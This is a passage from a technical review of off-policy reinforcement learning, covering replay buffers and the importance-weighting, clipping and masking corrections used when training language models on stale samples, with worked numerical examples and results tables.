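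The network matters because it has to estimate the values of rare actions from few examples. When the passive network copied the active network's values for every action, instead of learning from the recorded action alone, the gap shrank greatly and closed in some games. The passive network could therefore represent a good policy. In another test, the two agents shared their lower layers, which only the active agent trained. The more layers they shared, the better the passive agent did, and it matched the active one when it trained only the final layer. The effect of network shape is less clear, because Ostrovski and colleagues report in their main text that wider networks reduce the gap and deeper ones increase it, but describe the opposite pattern in an appendix.

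### A good policy that decays

In a stricter version of the experiment, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent normally, then split it into two identical copies. The active copy stopped learning but kept playing, and the passive copy trained on the resulting data. Although the passive copy started with a good policy and had an endless supply of data from that policy, its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games. Different starting weights cannot explain this collapse, because the two copies started with the same weights. Performance also collapsed, but more slowly, when the passive copy trained on a fixed set of the last million transitions, probably because those transitions came from many versions of the policy and so covered more actions.

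The collapse also occurred without Q-learning's maximum. In one variant, the passive network learned to predict the returns that followed each recorded action, without bootstrapping. Its prediction error on the data fell, but a policy that picked the action with the highest predicted return failed completely. As in the example with ten Bs, the average error was small but the ranking was wrong.

When 10 to 20 per cent of each batch came from the passive agent's own play, the gap narrowed substantially, and when half did, the gap disappeared.

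Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found the same pattern in DreamerV3, a different kind of agent. It learns a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do, and trains its policy inside that model. They ran each of 31 tasks three times, using simulated robots and small video games. Passive agents usually did worse than active ones, whether they received the active agent's batches in the original order or its complete buffer from the start. In a maze, the active agent's final route passed through places that appeared a median of 650 times in its buffer. For the two passive agents, the medians were 55 and 37, so they had gone to places where the world model was unreliable.

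Adding 10 per cent self-generated data generally brought the passive agents' performance back up to the active agent's. A version that collected data only when the world model's errors rose needed 5.67 per cent on average, ranging from 0.5 per cent on one game to 9.8 per cent on a robot-arm task. Chen and colleagues also trained on only the second half of the active agent's buffer, which they treated as expert data. This gave worse results than the full buffer because a competent agent's records contain few mistakes and few recoveries from them.

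### Live learning does not correct every error

Corrective feedback works directly when the agent observes the true value of its action, as in the two-action example. Kumar and colleagues show that bootstrapping can prevent this correction. They use a small tree in which every episode starts at the root and only the end states give a reward, so the agent visits the root much more often than any particular end state. If the end states have wrong values, the root's targets are wrong too, and further visits to the root only fit its value more closely to the wrong target. The network also treats some states alike, so a bad update to one can make the value of another less accurate.

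Value errors still rose for long periods in experiments that gave the learner every possible transition, which ruled out exploration and sampling noise as causes. To address this, Kumar and colleagues give more weight to transitions whose targets are likely to be accurate. Unlike importance weights, these weights depend on the estimated error in the target, not on which policy took the action.

Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024), in *MAD-TD*, measured the problem in an agent that was still collecting its own data. They trained TD3 to make a simulated dog walk and held out five per cent of its transitions. They reset the simulator to the state in each one and tried the current policy's action instead of the recorded one. The value network's error was larger for the current policy's actions than for the held-out ones, and overestimation grew as the number of updates per step rose from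 1 to 8 and 16. New data kept the values from diverging, but severe early overestimates faded slowly. Replacing five per cent of each batch with transitions that a learned model generated for the current policy's actions stabilised training at eight updates per step.

### Buffer size and the age of the data

Earlier research on replay focused on how much data to store. Liu (2017) found in a simple model of Q-learning that too much or too little memory slows learning (*The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*). Fedus and colleagues then varied the number of stored transitions and the age of the oldest policy that produced them separately. They tested Rainbow, an improved DQN, on 14 Atari games, with the number of updates held fixed. The table shows the median percentage change in score, rounded to whole numbers, relative to the standard setting of one million transitions and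 an oldest policy 250,000 updates old.

| Age of oldest policy (updates) | 100,000 stored | 316,000 stored | 1 million stored | 3.2 million stored | 10 million stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | −75 | −77 | −77 | −72 | −55 |
| 2.5 million | −78 | −74 | −57 | −17 | +29 |
| 250,000 | −70 | −57 | 0 | +13 | +18 |
| 25,000 | −32 | +12 | +17 | not run | not run |

Larger buffers usually did better at a given age, and younger data usually did better at a given size. But with the number of updates fixed, keeping younger data in a buffer of the same size requires more play. Moving from 2.5 million to 25,000 updates in the middle column means collecting a hundred times as much experience, so the gain is not due to age alone. Two other settings used the same amount of experience as the standard one. The score was about 32 per cent lower than the standard with 100,000 transitions and an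 age of 25,000 updates, and about 29 per cent higher with ten million transitions and an age of 2.5 million. The benefit of a larger buffer therefore outweighed the harm from older data.

With a replay buffer of ten million transitions, reducing the age of the oldest policy in the buffer from 2.5 million to 250,000 updates lowered the median gain. Fedus and colleagues attribute this to two games with very rare rewards, where an agent that samples only recent data may have no successes to learn from.

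The original DQN gained nothing from a buffer of ten million transitions. Adding n-step targets made a larger buffer useful. Rainbow, which adds n-step targets and three other components to DQN, lost its gain from a larger buffer when the n-step targets were removed, but not when any one of the other components was. An n-step target relies less on the agent's own estimates, which reduces one source of bias, but it includes more random rewards, which increases variance. It also introduces bias because the old policy chose the actions, and Rainbow does not correct for this. A large buffer may help because its contents change less abruptly. When Fedus and colleagues made the games less random, the benefit of a large buffer shrank but did not vanish, so variance explains only part of the benefit.

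The buffer's contents may matter more than its size. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) reports that in a simulated pinball game, a compressed buffer performed similarly to an ordinary one 50 times its size. Some newer agents have no buffer. For example, *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) uses PQN, which learns action values from fresh data gathered in many parallel copies of the environment.

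### Sampling recent data more often

Uniform sampling from a growing buffer favours old transitions, because they have had more chances to be chosen. Suppose the agent adds one transition and draws one sample at each step, and never deletes anything. After a million steps, it has drawn the 10,000th transition about 4.6 times on average, the 500,000th about 0.7 times and the 990,000th about 0.01 times. If it instead samples each transition with probability proportional to 1/age, all three averages lie between about 0.7 and 1.4.

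Fan and Ramadge explain why emphasising recent experience works. They bound the error of a value estimate by three terms: how badly the estimate fits its own bootstrapped targets, a bias from the difference between old and current policies, and a variance from the limited number of trajectories. Uniform sampling increases the bias by favouring data from policies far from the current one. It also increases the variance, which is lowest when the agent has used all transitions equally often. Sampling transitions in proportion to 1/age reduces both, so there is no trade-off in this case. This method beat uniform sampling on all five simulated robots they tested.

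However, their bound does not rule out the passive agents' failure. It averages the error over the actions in the data, so a large error on a rare action barely affects it. It also assumes that similar actions have similar values, which limits how wrong an extrapolation can be.

Preferring recent data also assumes that older data is less relevant. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, after the environment changes, discarding transitions by age helps only if the outdated ones are also the older ones. For example, if a robot alternates between two floor surfaces, its older data may fit the current floor better than its newer data does.

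### How much of the failure is bias and variance?

*Policy as Data* (Peng, Gordon and Brantley, 2026) treats the length of the replay window separately from coverage. It studies an agent that stores advantage estimates from past rounds and fits its policy to their average. The paper's bound contains the familiar trade-off between noise in a short window and outdated estimates in a long one. According to this bound, the best window length after t rounds is about t^(2/3), or 100 rounds after 1,000.

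The bound also contains a factor √C, where C measures how poorly the buffer covers the states that a good policy visits. If the buffer and the good policy visit a state equally often, but only one per cent of the buffer's visits include a particular action, C is at least 100 and √C is at least 10. If the action never appears, C is infinite. The factor multiplies both the sampling noise and the errors in the stored estimates, which no choice of window removes.

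Poor coverage can greatly increase the amount of data a learner needs, even without a neural network. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that must choose its data-collecting policy in advance. With two actions, 20 steps and at least 21 states, the number of episodes it needs in the worst case is on the order of 2²⁰ (about a million) divided by the square of the permitted error. This is like opening a combination lock by random guesses, whereas an active learner can master one step and then explore from there. Starting from a nearly optimal policy does not remove the problem.

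The passive Atari agents had an easier task, because an active learner had already found the rewarding states for them, yet variance was not the main reason they failed. In the experiment with identical copies, every importance weight is 1 at the start and new samples keep arriving, so the classical analysis does not predict a collapse. The trouble begins when the passive policy shifts towards actions that the frozen one rarely takes. If the frozen policy takes such an action 0.25 per cent of the time and the passive policy always takes it, the action's weight is 400, and two in a row have a weight of 160,000. An estimator with importance weights would therefore have enormous variance where coverage is poor. Q-learning does not use these weights, so poor coverage can instead lead it to a steady but wrong estimate.

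That error resembles reuse bias in that the learner favors whatever its estimates overrate, but it is a bias that even a constant supply of fresh samples from the old policy may not remove. A common remedy in offline learning, which *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes, is to keep the new policy close to actions that the data support. This brings back a version of the classical compromise, because the agent gives up some possible improvement to avoid unreliable estimates. Letting the agent act avoids that compromise, since its mistakes then determine which data it collects next.

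## How are a language model's stale samples corrected, and what does each correction cost?

Q-learning can use old transitions without importance weights because its target does not depend on how often the old policy took each action. Most language models instead learn by policy gradient, whose updates do depend on those frequencies. Because their responses can run to thousands of tokens, the variance of a full importance weight soon becomes unmanageable. Most of the simpler corrections that researchers have proposed vary far less, but they introduce a bias, and some can push the model in the wrong direction.

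### Four sources of off-policy data

Many systems generate a large batch of responses and split it into mini-batches for successive updates. With eight mini-batches, the last mini-batch is seven updates old when the trainer reaches it. Asynchronous generation adds more delay, which developers accept because it makes training two to three times as fast, according to *Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026).

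A single response can also come from several versions of the model, as in the system that *Li²SAO* (2026) describes. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026) conjecture in *Justifying Importance Sampling with Sliding Latest Policy Trajectories* that the importance weights of such mixed responses should vary less than those of responses generated entirely by the oldest version, because the later tokens come from a policy closer to the current one.

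The fourth source, which remains even without any delay, is rounding. Most systems generate text with one program and train with another, and the two add up numbers in different orders, so they compute slightly different token probabilities from the same parameters. The problem is worse in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts are used, and this can greatly change a token's probability. If the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the token's weight is 900.

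Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split a token's weight into these two kinds of mismatch:

π(yₜ)/b(yₜ) = [π_old(yₜ)/b(yₜ)] · [π(yₜ)/π_old(yₜ)]

b is the old model as the generating program runs it, and π_old is the same model as the training program runs it. The first factor is the numerical mismatch between the two programs, and the second is staleness. A trainer that recomputes the old probabilities with its own program gets π_old instead of b, so it needs the probabilities saved during generation to compute the first factor.

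For mixture-of-experts models, Zheng and colleagues also examine Routing Replay, which makes the trainer use the experts recorded earlier. This brings the probabilities closer together but introduces bias, because the trainer then improves a model with fixed experts instead of the one that will choose its own.

Data can be stale without having been reused. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a batch fresh if the trainer has never used it for an update, however old the policy that generated it. A fresh but stale response can still satisfy the classical requirement that the target policy be independent of the sample, since the current parameters were trained on other responses. This independence fails if the system's timing makes some responses more likely to reach the trainer than others. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes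 systems that discard late responses, which tend to be the long ones. A second pass over the same responses brings back target bias, which none of the corrections below removes.

### GRPO's objective

For each prompt, GRPO maximises the average over its group of G responses of

(1/|yᵢ|) · Σₜ min{ ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − κ, 1 + κ) Aᵢ }

where |yᵢ| is the number of tokens in response i, Aᵢ is its advantage and ρᵢₜ is the current policy's probability of token t divided by the old policy's. The clipping is the same as in PPO.

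The group's mean reward replaces the critic's predictions, and it includes the reward of the response being scored. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that, compared with averaging only the other responses' rewards, this only multiplies the gradient by (G − 1)/G, where G is the number of responses in the group. With four responses, the factor is 3/4, which a higher learning rate cancels. This result applies to a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

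### One weight for the response or one for each token

For a response with advantage A, the two basic estimates of the gradient are

whole-response weight: (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T) · A · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ)

token weights: A · Σₜ ρₜ ∇ log π(yₜ)

The ordinary importance sampling estimate is unbiased for a fixed target policy, but its variance can grow exponentially with the sequence length T. Correcting only the probability of each token in its recorded context leaves a bias, because those contexts still occur as often as they did under the old policy. Li and Liu (2025) put this bias on the order of T² times the largest distance between the policies at any token.

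Zheng and colleagues explain why token weights work at all. If each ratio is close to 1, it can be written as 1 + δₜ, and the product is then

(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)…(1 + δ_T) ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_T

Replacing the product with this sum gives the token-weighted gradient but drops every term that multiplies two or more δs. A response of T tokens has T(T − 1)/2 pairs of δs, or 499,500 when T is 1,000, which gives the factor of T².

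To see how both methods behave, suppose every response has 1,000 tokens, each either A or B, and the old policy chose between them with equal probability. The reward is 1 if the response contains between 501 and 530 As and 0 otherwise. The policy's only parameter is p, the probability that a token is A. The advantage is the reward minus the old policy's average reward, 0.46.

Suppose first that training has moved p from 0.5 to 0.505. The true gradient is +17.4, so p should rise further. On average, token weights give +21.3 and whole-response weights give exactly +17.4. Single-response estimates have a standard deviation of 22 with token weights and 29 with whole-response weights, so either method works.

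Suppose p has reached 0.55. A typical response now has 550 As, which is too many, and the true gradient is −11.6. Token weights still give +21.3 on average, with a standard deviation of 22 per response, so a batch of a hundred responses would almost certainly push p the wrong way. Whole-response weights give the correct average of −11.6, but the standard deviation per response is about 14,000. The learner would need more than a million responses to get even the sign right reliably.

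GRPO's clipping doesn't help here. Each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9, inside the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, so no token is clipped.

In *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) propose an intermediate weight that multiplies the ratios only up to the current token. They prove that it is unbiased and varies less than the whole-response weight, for the same reason as per-decision weights. The proof assumes that the learner knows each token's true advantage under the current policy, but their practical algorithm uses the reward of the finished response, whose later tokens came from the old policy. In the example with p = 0.55, this gives an average gradient of about −7, which has the right sign but the wrong size.

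Token weights can be enough if the objective is changed. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) adds a penalty for moving away from a reference policy and counts the later penalties each token causes against that token. Under the assumptions of its theorem, token weights then lead to the same final policy without the full product.

### Truncation, masking and clipping

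Truncation caps the weights of the samples that the current policy favours most compared with the old one, which pulls the estimate towards the old policy's value, as in the earlier two-action example. Masking also reduces the influence of such samples, but by dropping them.

The clipping in PPO and GRPO does not limit the weight of a token that has a negative advantage and has become more likely. If the ratio of such a token's new probability to its old one is 900, the token gets a weight of 900. This is sensible if the model has really become 900 times more likely to write the token, but harmful if the ratio comes from rounding.

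A ratio also measures relative change, which can be a poor guide to how much the policy has moved. Raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles its ratio but moves the probability by only 0.1 percentage points, while lowering another's from 0.9 to 0.75 moves it by 15 points and keeps the ratio within the usual range. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore bases the mask on an estimate of the distance between the two distributions instead of on the ratio.

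A less obvious drawback of limiting the weights is that adding the same constant to every reward changes the average gradient, whereas with full weights it has no effect. In the earlier example, the old policy picked B 10 per cent of the time and the current one picks it 90 per cent of the time. If both actions always earn 1, the true gradient is zero. Capping the weights at 3 gives an average gradient of −0.67, so the learner makes B less likely even though both actions are equally good.

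Subtracting the group's mean reward prevents this error, because equal rewards then give zero advantages. Han and Hu prove that this is enough for whole-response weights. With limited token weights, it generally leaves a bias unless the learner also subtracts the expected value of the weighted gradient direction, ρₜ∇ log π(yₜ), a step they call score centering. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the ratios with a related correction and uses no weights, masks or clipping.

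### GSPO's length-normalised weight

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) gives the whole response one weight but takes the T-th root of the product:

s = (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T)^(1/T)

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO then clips s for the whole response (*HISPO*, 2026). The root prevents the weight from exploding but removes nearly all the correction. If every token's ratio is 1.01, the true weight is 2.7 for a response of 100 tokens and about 21,000 for one of 1,000, but GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01. *VESPO* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a bias that depends on length.

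Because s stays so close to 1, GSPO behaves much like a method that has no weights but leaves out responses whose probability has changed too much. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing the weights from GSPO while keeping the clipping. The learning curves with and without weights mostly overlapped, so GSPO's correction probably comes mostly from the clipping.

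### VESPO's choice of an intermediate distribution

Shen and colleagues start from the observation that changing the weights changes the distribution the learner averages over. If W is the whole-response weight and the learner uses φ(W) instead, it is in effect averaging over responses from a distribution Q, where

Q(y) is proportional to b(y) · φ(W(y))

With φ(W) = W, Q is the current policy. With φ(W) = 1, it is the old one. They therefore choose Q first and derive φ from it. They want Q to be close to the old policy, so that the recorded samples are informative, but they reward it for favouring responses that have become more likely. They also limit the average of W under Q, which keeps the variance under control. In symbols, Q minimises

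KL(Q‖b) − α · E_Q[log W], subject to E_Q[W] ≤ C

The solution is φ(W) = W^α · exp(−λW), where λ depends on the limit C. In practice, they rescale it so that φ(1) = 1:

φ(W) = W^c₁ · exp(c₂(1 − W))

For responses with positive advantages, c₁ = 2 and c₂ = 3. A weight of 0.5 then becomes 1.12, a weight of 2 becomes 0.20, and a weight of 5 becomes 0.00015. No response counts more than about 1.2 times as much as one whose probability has not changed. For responses with negative advantages, c₁ = 3 and c₂ = 2, so the learner does less to suppress bad responses that have already become unlikely.

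The derivation explains the shape of φ but not the two constants, which Shen and colleagues chose for performance. The estimate is still biased. The table compares the methods in the 1,000-token example with p = 0.55, where the true gradient is −11.6.

| Correction | Average gradient | Standard deviation, one response |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | +21.5 | 100 |
| Token weights | +21.3 | 22 |
| GSPO without clipping, rescaled for length | +21.2 | 99 |
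| Whole-response weights | −11.6 | 14,000 |
| Whole-response weights, capped at 3 | −4.2 | 22 |
| Whole-response weights, responses above 3 dropped | −6.2 | 17 |
| VESPO | −7.2 | 17 |

The last three methods underestimate the gradient, but their estimates have the right sign and a manageable variance. The example suits them because the rewarded responses have 501 to 530 As, between the 500 that the old policy typically writes and the 550 that the current one does, so the old data contain many of them. If only responses with 600 As were rewarded, the old policy would almost never have written one, and no reweighting could make up for the missing data.

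M2PO controls the variance by limiting the mean squared weight, and VCPO does so by adjusting the learning rate to the effective sample size.

### Trust-region masking

Token weights give the correct gradient when the two policies are identical, so a natural safeguard is to use them only while the policies remain close. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, work out how close that must be. They compare the true change in expected return with the change that the token-weighted objective predicts. If ε is the largest total variation distance between the policies at any token (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the error is

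2T(T − 1) · ε²

Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds that grow with T^(3/2) or T. For a response of T = 4,096 tokens and a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token, the classical bound is 1,677. Their best bound is 8.2, or 4.1 with more information about the policies. Expected return cannot change by more than 1, so even a bound of 4.1 guarantees very little.

Worst-case bounds are also pessimistic. In the 1,000-token example with p = 0.505, the classical bound is 50 and the best new bound is about 2.1, while the actual error is less than 0.01. With p = 0.55, the token-weighted objective predicts an expected return of 1.5, but the true value is 0.11, so the actual error is 1.4.

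Trust-region masking drops a whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. Dropping only that token would keep the later tokens, which were generated from it. For example, if a rounding error makes the old model write a wrong number that the current model would never write, every later step of the calculation depends on that number.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the divergence to be below the threshold in every context the model could reach. The mask never drops a response when this condition holds, so a dropped response means the condition has failed and the bound no longer applies. The share of accepted responses is therefore useful mainly as a test of the condition. Li and colleagues also derive a weaker guarantee that doesn't need the condition, but it subtracts the share of rejected responses and the distance between the two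 policies over whole responses.

Masking by the worst token is also biased against long responses. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, the mask keeps 90 per cent of responses with 100 tokens, 37 per cent of those with 1,000, and 2 per cent of those with 4,000. *FlashREINFORCE* avoids this by averaging the divergence over the response. It estimates each token's divergence from the probability of the sampled token alone:

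d = b · log(b/π) + (1 − b) · log((1 − b)/(1 − π))

where b and π are the old and current probabilities of that token. An average can hide a single bad token, however. If one token's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.001, its d is about 5.9, but this adds only 0.006 to the average over 1,000 tokens, far below the recommended threshold of 0.05.

A limit on the worst token has the opposite weakness, because it misses small shifts that add up to a large one. In the example with p = 0.55, every token has a divergence of only 0.005, so a limit of 0.05 on the worst token accepts every response, while a limit of 0.001 on the average rejects them all. Li and colleagues tested each limit separately and also propose combining them, which catches both single outliers and gradual drift.

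### Group-mass capping

He and colleagues return to whole-response weights and change how the learner limits them. Instead of capping each weight separately, group-mass capping limits the average weight in the group of responses to one prompt. If the average w̄ exceeds 1 + ε, it multiplies every weight in the group by

(1 + ε)/w̄

Suppose four responses have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 7, which average 2, and the limit is 1.2. Group-mass capping multiplies all four by 0.6 to bring the average down to 1.2, giving 0.12, 0.18, 0.3 and 4.2. Truncation would change only the last weight, lowering it to 1.2, and masking would set that weight to 0. Only group-mass capping preserves the relative sizes of the weights, and therefore the direction of the group's gradient.

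He and colleagues prove that the same upper bound on the mean squared size of the gradient estimate holds for any method that never increases a weight and keeps the group's average weight at or below 1 + ε. Within this class, they look for the smallest bias. The exact bias depends on directions the learner does not know, so they minimise an upper bound on it that is proportional to the total weight removed. Several rules do equally well by this measure, but of these, only group-mass capping preserves the direction.

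Their convergence bound shows where delay matters. After N updates with step size η, the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

1/(ηN) + (1 + ε)η + [(1 + ε)³/log²(1 + 2ε)] · η⁴ · τ̄₄

where τ̄₄ is the average fourth power of the delay. Full whole-response weights are unbiased however old the data are, so delay enters only through the bias from limiting them. For a method that drops every response with a weight above 1 + ε, the last term has the same form but a larger coefficient. With ε = 0.2, it is about 460 times as large, although both figures are upper bounds and say little about the actual difference.

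For two fixed policies, the bias also disappears as the group grows, because the average weight approaches 1 and the cap stops applying. Capping each weight separately leaves a bias in groups of any size. But the advantage depends on how quickly the average settles. In the example with p = 0.55, the variance of the weights is about 21,000, so a group would need far more than 21,000 responses for its average to settle near 1. He and colleagues therefore describe the benefit of larger groups as local, meaning limited to policies that still assign similar probabilities to the same responses.

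### Advantages from old continuations

The problem of stale advantages described for PPO also affects language models, and token weights do not fix it. Suppose an old model solved 50 per cent of problems without a calculator but only 20 per cent with one, because it usually misread the result. The recorded advantage of calling the calculator is then negative, even if the current model reads the result correctly and would solve 90 per cent of problems with it. Because token weights are never negative, no weight on the decision to call the calculator can make this sample encourage it.

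Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, call this advantage staleness. Their method, Coupled Off-Policy Correction, trains a critic to predict the reward from each point in a response. It then builds the advantage from the critic's later temporal-difference errors, giving each one a clipped ratio. They prove that the critic converges to the value of a policy that picks each token with a probability proportional to

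b(a | s) · clip(ρ(a | s), 1 − κ₁, 1 + κ₂)

The critic evaluates the old policy if the ratios are left out, and the current policy if they are used unclipped, though unclipped ratios add variance. Suppose there are two tokens, and the probability of the first has risen from 0.1 to 0.3. Clipping the ratios to between 0.8 and 1.2 gives the tokens weights of 0.12 and 0.72. Once these are normalised to sum to 1, the critic is evaluating a policy that picks the first token about 14 per cent of the time, which is only about a fifth of the way from the old probability to the current one.

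Errors in the weight and in the advantage interact. If Δ is the error in the weight, e the error in the advantage, and A the true advantage under the current policy, the error in their product is

Δ · A + ρ · e + Δ · e

Correcting only the weight or only the advantage can make the update worse, because their errors can offset each other. Suppose the true ratio is 2 and the true advantage is 0.5, so their product is 1. A clipped weight of 1.2 and an overestimated advantage of 0.8 give 0.96, close to the true value. Correcting only the advantage lowers the product to 0.6, and correcting only the weight raises it to 1.6. The two also interact in the variance, because the squared weight multiplies the uncertainty in the advantage. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers should set the two corrections together, though their formulas do not give the best combination.

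### Objectives without weights

Another approach is to stop making old data imitate new data. Simply deleting the weights from the policy gradient removes the variance they add, but the estimate then averages over the old policy's responses, as *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) points out. In the table above, this gives a gradient of the wrong sign. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, instead choose an objective whose solution the learner can find from old responses. Their method, OAPL, looks for the policy that maximises

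E_π[R] − β · KL(π‖b)

The first term is the expected reward and the second penalises distance from the policy that generated the data. The best policy for this objective has a known form:

π*(y | x) = b(y | x) · exp((R(x, y) − V*(x))/β)

where V*(x) = β · log E_b[exp(R/β)]. The average in V* is over the old policy's responses, so the learner can estimate it from a recorded group. Taking logarithms gives an equation that π* satisfies for every response, and OAPL trains the model to satisfy it by minimising the squared difference between the two sides:

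[β · log(π(y | x)/b(y | x)) − (R(x, y) − V̂(x))]²

If V̂ is exact, π* makes this zero for every response, so any policy can generate the responses, provided they cover everything π* might generate. The ratio still appears, but only inside a logarithm, which turns the product of a thousand token ratios into a sum, so a few responses can no longer dominate the batch. In the example with p = 0.55, the logarithm of the weight has a mean of about −5 and a standard deviation of 3.2, while the weight itself has a standard deviation of about 145.

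This correction limits how far the learner can improve on the old policy in one round. Suppose the old policy solves a problem 20 per cent of the time, correct answers earn 1, and β is 1. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7, which raises the success rate to 40 per cent. To improve further, the learner has to generate new responses with the improved policy and repeat the process. Two more rounds would bring the rate to 65 and then 83 per cent. A smaller β allows a larger step, but if the old policy never solves the problem, no value of β helps.

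Ritter and colleagues describe OAPL as unbiased, but this is true only if V̂ is exact. V̂ is estimated from the logarithm of a sample average, which is too low on average. With four responses per problem in this example, V̂ averages 0.26 instead of the true 0.30, and the error shrinks with more responses. Repeated passes over the same responses can also fit chance features of that sample, as they can with weighted methods.

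*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) finds that the actual target of such weight-free objectives can be more cautious than the exponential formula suggests, especially for responses with high advantages and when β is small. This caution limits how far a few lucky responses can move the model, which may explain part of the methods' success.

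## How stale can a language model's samples be before training suffers?

Language models can learn from samples hundreds of updates old, but training can also collapse when the samples are only two updates old. No single number of updates marks the limit, because the outcome depends on the off-policy correction, the learning rate, the task, and whether the supply of old samples keeps improving. Deliberately reusing old samples can raise accuracy or save computation, but simple versions have often done harm.

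### Training on samples 256 updates old

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Prosperity before Collapse*, trained six models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics problems. In the stale condition, the version of the model that generated each response was 256 to 259 updates behind the trainer. In the fresh condition, it was 0 to 3 updates behind, because they used each batch of responses for four updates. The table gives average accuracy (%) on eight sets of mathematics problems. M2PO is their own method.

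| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, stale | M2PO, stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

With stale samples, GRPO lost between 2.6 and 10.6 percentage points of accuracy. Zheng and colleagues removed the clipping to find out whether it or the data caused the loss. Accuracy then rose well above that of clipped GRPO, and in some runs it matched training on fresh samples before it collapsed. The stale samples therefore held enough information to learn from, but clipping had suppressed part of it.

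### Why clipping removes the uncertain tokens

GRPO stops a token's gradient when an update has already pushed its probability ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. Ratios leave this range more easily where the model is uncertain. A language model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising a token's score by 0.3 increases a probability of 0.1 to 0.13, a ratio of 1.30, but increases a probability of 0.99 only to 0.993, a ratio of 1.003.

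Zheng and colleagues analyzed 90 million tokens from one of their runs and found that the further a token's ratio was from 1, the higher its average entropy, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens. At high-entropy tokens the model has several plausible continuations, so clipping these tokens discards some of the most useful information. But they also have the most extreme weights, and Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse without clipping to those weights.

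M2PO (Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization) limits an average over the whole batch instead of each token's ratio, ρ. It calculates (log ρ)² for every token that GRPO's clipping could affect, then drops the tokens with the largest values, one at a time, until the average is no more than 0.04. It squares log ρ because otherwise tokens that have become more likely would cancel out those that have become less likely.

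Suppose a batch has 1,000 such tokens, 990 with a ratio of 1.1 and ten with a ratio of 5. The average squared log-ratio is 0.035, below M2PO's limit of 0.04, so M2PO keeps them all, while GRPO would clip the ten. With twenty tokens at a ratio of 5, the average would be 0.061, and M2PO would drop nine of the twenty. M2PO therefore allows large ratios as long as they are rare. On the 32-billion-parameter model with stale samples, 1.22 per cent of tokens lost their gradient under GRPO and 0.06 per cent under M2PO. With fresh samples, GRPO's figure was 0.05 per cent. The same limit of 0.04 worked for all six models.

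*Stale but Stable* (2026) adapts the clipping range to staleness. A narrow range for every token slows learning from the reliable ones, while a wide range for every token gives the stalest ones too much influence.

M2PO still weights each token separately, so it keeps the bias that token-level weights have on long responses. The comparison does not isolate the effect of staleness, because it includes no M2PO run on fresh samples. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, M2PO on stale samples beat GRPO on fresh samples by 3.6 points and dropped fewer tokens than GRPO clipped, so part of its gain may come from a better limit that would also help with fresh samples. Zheng and colleagues also tested each model every 50 steps and reported the version with the best average on the same eight problem sets. This favours versions that scored well by chance and can hide a later decline.

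### A constant lag is not a fixed log

In these experiments, the old samples kept improving because they came from successively better versions of the model. At update 1,000, the trainer received responses from version 744, which had already learned a great deal. With a fixed log of the original model's responses, the lag would have been 1,000 updates by then and kept growing.

The first 256 updates come closer to that case. No version was 256 updates old yet, so the trainer used responses from the original model, with different problems each time. Training reward on the 32-billion-parameter model plateaued during this phase, even with M2PO, and caught up only after better responses began to arrive. This fits the limit described earlier for other off-policy methods, where the learner can improve only so much from old responses before it needs new ones.

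The design also leaves out reuse bias, because the trainer had not used any of these responses before.

The policy had also moved less than the number of updates suggests. After 256 updates, GRPO clipped only about one token in eighty on the largest model. The share of tokens outside the clipping range was somewhat higher, because GRPO clips only those that an update would push further out, but most token probabilities had changed little.

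### Effective sample size before a collapse

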